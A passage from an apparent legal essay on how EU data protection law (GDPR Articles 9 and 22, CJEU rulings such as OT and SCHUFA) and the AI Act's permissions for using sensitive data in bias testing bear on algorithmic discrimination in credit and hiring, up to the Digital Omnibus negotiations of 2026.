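The average pay gap was 400 euros, of which education explains 200. A model fitted without ethnic origin produces a gap of 240 euros. If the firm includes ethnic origin when it fits the model, it can estimate the pay penalty for ethnic origin separately and remove it, which leaves a gap of 200 euros. The finished model needs only a person's education, so using it may well comply with Article 22(4), but Article 9 still restricts the data needed to build it. The method also assumes that the regression has the right form and that it is fair to pay more for education. The second assumption is doubtful if the minority had worse access to schools.

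In 2017, Michael Veale and Reuben Binns looked for ways to reduce discrimination when an organisation does not hold sensitive data. A trusted third party could hold the data, compare it with the organisation's decisions and report any gap, or help to train a fairer model. Organisations could also share what they have learned about where discrimination tends to arise, so that a lender knows which variables have caused problems elsewhere. Or they could search their own data for clusters of people whom the model treats unusually, and investigate who these people are. Only the third party can measure a gap between known groups, as the other two approaches can only suggest where to look. However, the third party would still need a legal basis for holding the data, and people would have to trust it.

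### Casey's prediction

In 2018, Bryan Casey, then a law student at Stanford, predicted that audits and data protection by design would "likely become the new gold standard" for companies that use machine learning. He believed the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, but he expected these wider duties to matter more. A rejected applicant may learn that her postcode counted against her, but she can't tell from this whether the lender rejects most people of her ethnic origin. Regulators and campaign groups can look at the whole pattern of decisions and hire experts.

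He also pointed to the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), in which the EU's advisory body of data protection regulators told companies to check their datasets for bias often, both during design and in use. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* notes that the guidelines also advise audits of algorithms. Casey added that a company unsure whether it needs an impact assessment may have to carry one out to show that it doesn't. He quoted Edwards and Veale, who also expected such assessments to become the norm for algorithmic systems.

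The guidelines are not binding, however. Casey's evidence that audits work comes mainly from researchers and journalists who tested other people's systems, but he applied it to impact assessments, which companies carry out on their own systems. The Working Party recommended only that companies consider publishing these assessments, and said a summary could be enough. Outside auditors might therefore never see the figures they need to check a company's conclusions.

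## How law and scholarship answered, 2017 to 2026

Goodman and Flaxman wrote about the GDPR two years before it applied, so they had no judgments on it to work from. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since ruled on several of the provisions they discussed, and the EU has passed new rules on testing for bias.

### Data that indirectly reveal something sensitive

The CJEU faced the choice between the minimal and maximal readings in 2022, in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, a case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law rather than algorithms. The law required people in public service and heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations included the name of the person's partner, which, as the law firm Van Bael & Bellis explains in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation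 of Special Personal Data*, could indirectly reveal the person's sexual orientation. They didn't state anyone's orientation, so Article 9 would not have applied on the minimal reading.

The Court held that Article 9 covers personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information concerning a natural person", as quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. The article's wording offered some support for a narrower view. It covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions or religion, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, which could suggest that health and sexuality need a more direct link. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court rejected this view because it would protect some kinds of sensitive data less than others and would not fit the rest of the GDPR.

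This rules out the minimal reading. A controller can't escape Article 9 by deleting the column for ethnic origin if the other data still reveal it. But the judgment doesn't go as far as the maximal reading, because data can be correlated with a characteristic without revealing it. A partner's name is close to proof of a person's sexual orientation. In the lending example, the district identifies the right group only 80% of the time, and each of the weak variables does little better than chance. Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories of data* calls it "unclear where to draw the line".

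Two later judgments extended the Court's approach. *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) was about Facebook's collection of data on its users' visits to other websites and apps, such as dating services. The Court held that such data fall under Article 9 if they reveal sensitive information, whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company wanted it. *Lindenapotheke* (2024) concerned customers who ordered medicines from a pharmacist through Amazon. The Court treated the orders as health data because the medicines were probably for the customers themselves, even though some might have been for other people.

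Article 9 therefore doesn't require certainty. But in all three cases, anyone could draw the conclusion from one person's data by ordinary reasoning. For example, people who order medicine usually have a condition that needs treatment. None of the judgments dealt with a pattern that appears only across thousands of people, and none set a minimum probability. The GDPR's preamble suggests a limit. Under Recital 51, photographs should not systematically count as sensitive data, although a portrait often indicates someone's ethnic origin better than a postcode does. But because the Court considers intention irrelevant, a lender would find it hard to argue that it used the district only to predict repayment. A mere statistical correlation is probably not enough to make data sensitive, but a strong proxy, such as an address in a highly segregated city, might be.

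### Credit scores and explanations

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, the CJEU agreed with Goodman and Flaxman's reading of Article 22. *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score. It was clear that the scoring was automated and that refusing credit is significant. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the difficulty was whether SCHUFA had made a decision at all, since the bank had refused the loan.

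The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse. If only the bank's refusal counted, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work, according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The bank could have an employee sign the refusal, and the agency could say it had only done preparatory work.

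This matters for discrimination because Article 22(4), which restricts the use of sensitive data in automated decisions, now applies to the agency that builds the model as well as to the lender. Read with *OT*, it could mean an agency needs explicit consent to use addresses that reveal ethnic origin. The Court also mentioned the discriminatory effects described in Recital 71 when explaining why the rule is strict, which gives that non-binding paragraph some practical weight.

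It is still unclear how much a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A bank that treats the score as one of ten factors may fall outside the ruling. The Court also sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption allowed SCHUFA's scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons. At the time, the German provision let agencies use addresses in a credit score if they also used other data and told the person beforehand. German lawmakers had thus explicitly allowed a proxy that the maximal reading would forbid.

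The Court has also largely settled the dispute over explanations. Goodman and Flaxman first wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation, but weakened this to "may" in the later version of their article. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right exists. They pointed out that only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of a specific decision, and argued that the binding articles, which promise "meaningful information about the logic involved", require only a general description of the system. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people to use their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. The Court took a position close to theirs in 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who could not get a phone contract for 10 euros a month (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects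 are entitled to explanations*, 2025). The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer had a right to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company doesn't have to disclose its algorithm, but it must explain the procedure and principles it applied. If it objects that these are trade secrets, a court or regulator can examine them in private (Data Protection Hub, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*).

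### Permission to test for bias

Goodman proposed audits, but Article 9 restricts the data they need. In 2023, Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius examined whether the GDPR needs a new exception for such audits. They concluded that in many circumstances the GDPR prevents organisations from using sensitive data to test their systems. Consent is a weak basis when a job applicant fears that refusing will count against her, and the exception for a substantial public interest applies only if a specific law provides for it. They set out arguments for and against a new exception. It would help organisations discover unintended discrimination, but merely storing people's ethnicity or religion interferes with their privacy, the data could leak, and organisations could use the exception as a pretext for collecting more.

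Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created a limited exception that let providers of "high-risk" systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Providers are the organisations that develop these systems and put them on the market. The Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. A bank that bought its scoring model from someone else was a "deployer" and could not rely on the exception.

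In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a wider exception as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The part on AI became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. A new Article 4a takes over the permission from Article 10(5) and extends it to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk. The preamble describes bias detection and correction as a "substantial public interest", which ties the permission to the GDPR exception that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius had found insufficient without such a law.

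An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- It limits reuse of the sensitive data and protects them with up-to-date measures, such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them see the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
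- It records why it needed the data.

Using the data must also be "strictly necessary". The EU's data protection authorities asked for this standard in a January 2026 joint opinion, as National Law Review reports. The final agreement restored it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Some of these conditions hinder audits. The ban on sharing seems to exclude the trusted third party that Veale and Binns had suggested, and perhaps outside auditors too, unless they count as acting on the company's behalf. The duty to delete makes it harder to repeat a test. A lender that corrects its model in January and deletes its records of ethnic origin will have to collect them again to check in December whether the problem has returned. Article 4a also does not help the lender get the data, because applicants may still refuse to state their ethnic origin.

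The extended permission also "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, according to the new article as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers of high-risk systems do have a duty to examine their data for bias, but the same regulation postponed that duty because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

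| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data for bias tests (AI Act, Article 4a) | Applies |
| Providers' duty to check data for bias in hiring, credit scoring and some insurance | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| The same duty for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Starts on 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 9 and 22 of the GDPR | Unchanged since 2016 |
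| Proposed amendments to the GDPR | Still under negotiation |

Even after December 2027, the provider of a credit-scoring model will be able to assess its own compliance. Among the uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. Article 77 comes closer to the audits Goodman wanted. It lets a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, see a high-risk system's documentation through the authority that supervises the market. If the documentation doesn't show whether the system discriminates, the public body can ask that authority to organise a technical test. Providers don't have to produce most of this documentation until the high-risk rules apply.

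### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The other part of the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. A leaked draft would have limited much of Article 9 to data that directly reveal something sensitive, which would have undone *OT* and brought back something like the minimal reading. The Commission left this change out of the proposal it published in November 2025.

According to a note by the Council of the EU, the published proposal did include an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system's data even though the controller was not trying to process them. The proposal would also have rewritten Article 22. Critics of a bank that relies on the contract exception can now object that a loan officer could have made the decision instead, and the new wording would have ruled out that objection.

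EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, saw this as weakening one of the GDPR's main safeguards. A compromise text that circulated among member states in early 2026 appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A draft report in the European Parliament that June also largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

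The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. It would allow sensitive data in AI training only if they remained there incidentally, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, as Tomas Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations on a final text can start only after that.

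*OT* makes such an exception more important to developers, because the more kinds of data Article 9 covers, the harder it is to assemble a large training set that contains none of them. But the exception would also make deletion the standard response to sensitive data. A company that found ethnic origin in its training data would presumably have to delete it unless it could meet the conditions for a bias test under Article 4a. Goodman and Flaxman had argued that deleting sensitive data often fails to prevent discrimination.

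### Enforcing equality through data protection law

In *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Philipp Hacker proposed using the GDPR to enforce the standards of equality law. He argued that equality law has suitable concepts, such as indirect discrimination, but that victims struggle to enforce it. They have to present facts that suggest discrimination before the burden of proof shifts, and a rejected applicant has access to neither the model nor the other applicants' results. A data protection regulator can demand both and can impose large fines. The GDPR's requirement that processing be lawful and fair gives regulators a way to apply equality law's standards.

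The Dutch data protection authority did something similar in a scandal over childcare benefits. The tax administration had used applicants' nationality as an indicator in a model that flagged risky claims. Nationality is not on the Article 9 list, but the authority still found the processing discriminatory and therefore improper, and in December 2021 it fined the administration 2.75 million euros. This supports Hacker's view that the GDPR's general principles can cover discrimination that its list of sensitive data misses. But the fine came late, eleven months after the scandal had brought down the Dutch government.

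Zuiderveen Borgesius also considers data protection law useful against discrimination, but he describes several limits in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*. Regulators have few staff and little money for the number of organisations they supervise. Many of the GDPR's norms are vague, so companies can't be sure what "fair" processing requires and regulators find it harder to prove a breach. The law also covers only personal data, which leaves out part of algorithmic decision-making. When a lender uses a model to score applicants, their records and individual scores are personal data. But a rule that people in district 2 default more often is not about anyone identifiable, so the GDPR may not apply to the model itself.

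*SCHUFA* makes this gap in scope less serious, because the Court treated the score itself as a decision. Judgments can also clarify vague norms, but slowly. *OT* came more than four years after the GDPR began to apply, and *SCHUFA* five and a half.

Equality law has sometimes worked without help from data protection law. In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against a lender that had refused a man credit for an online purchase. The lender had scored him on his sex, age, first language and place of residence without looking at his income, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The Tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of 100,000 euros. Article 9 of the GDPR would have been little use to him, because it lists none of those four characteristics. But the lender had used sex and language directly, so nobody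 had to show that another variable was a proxy for them.
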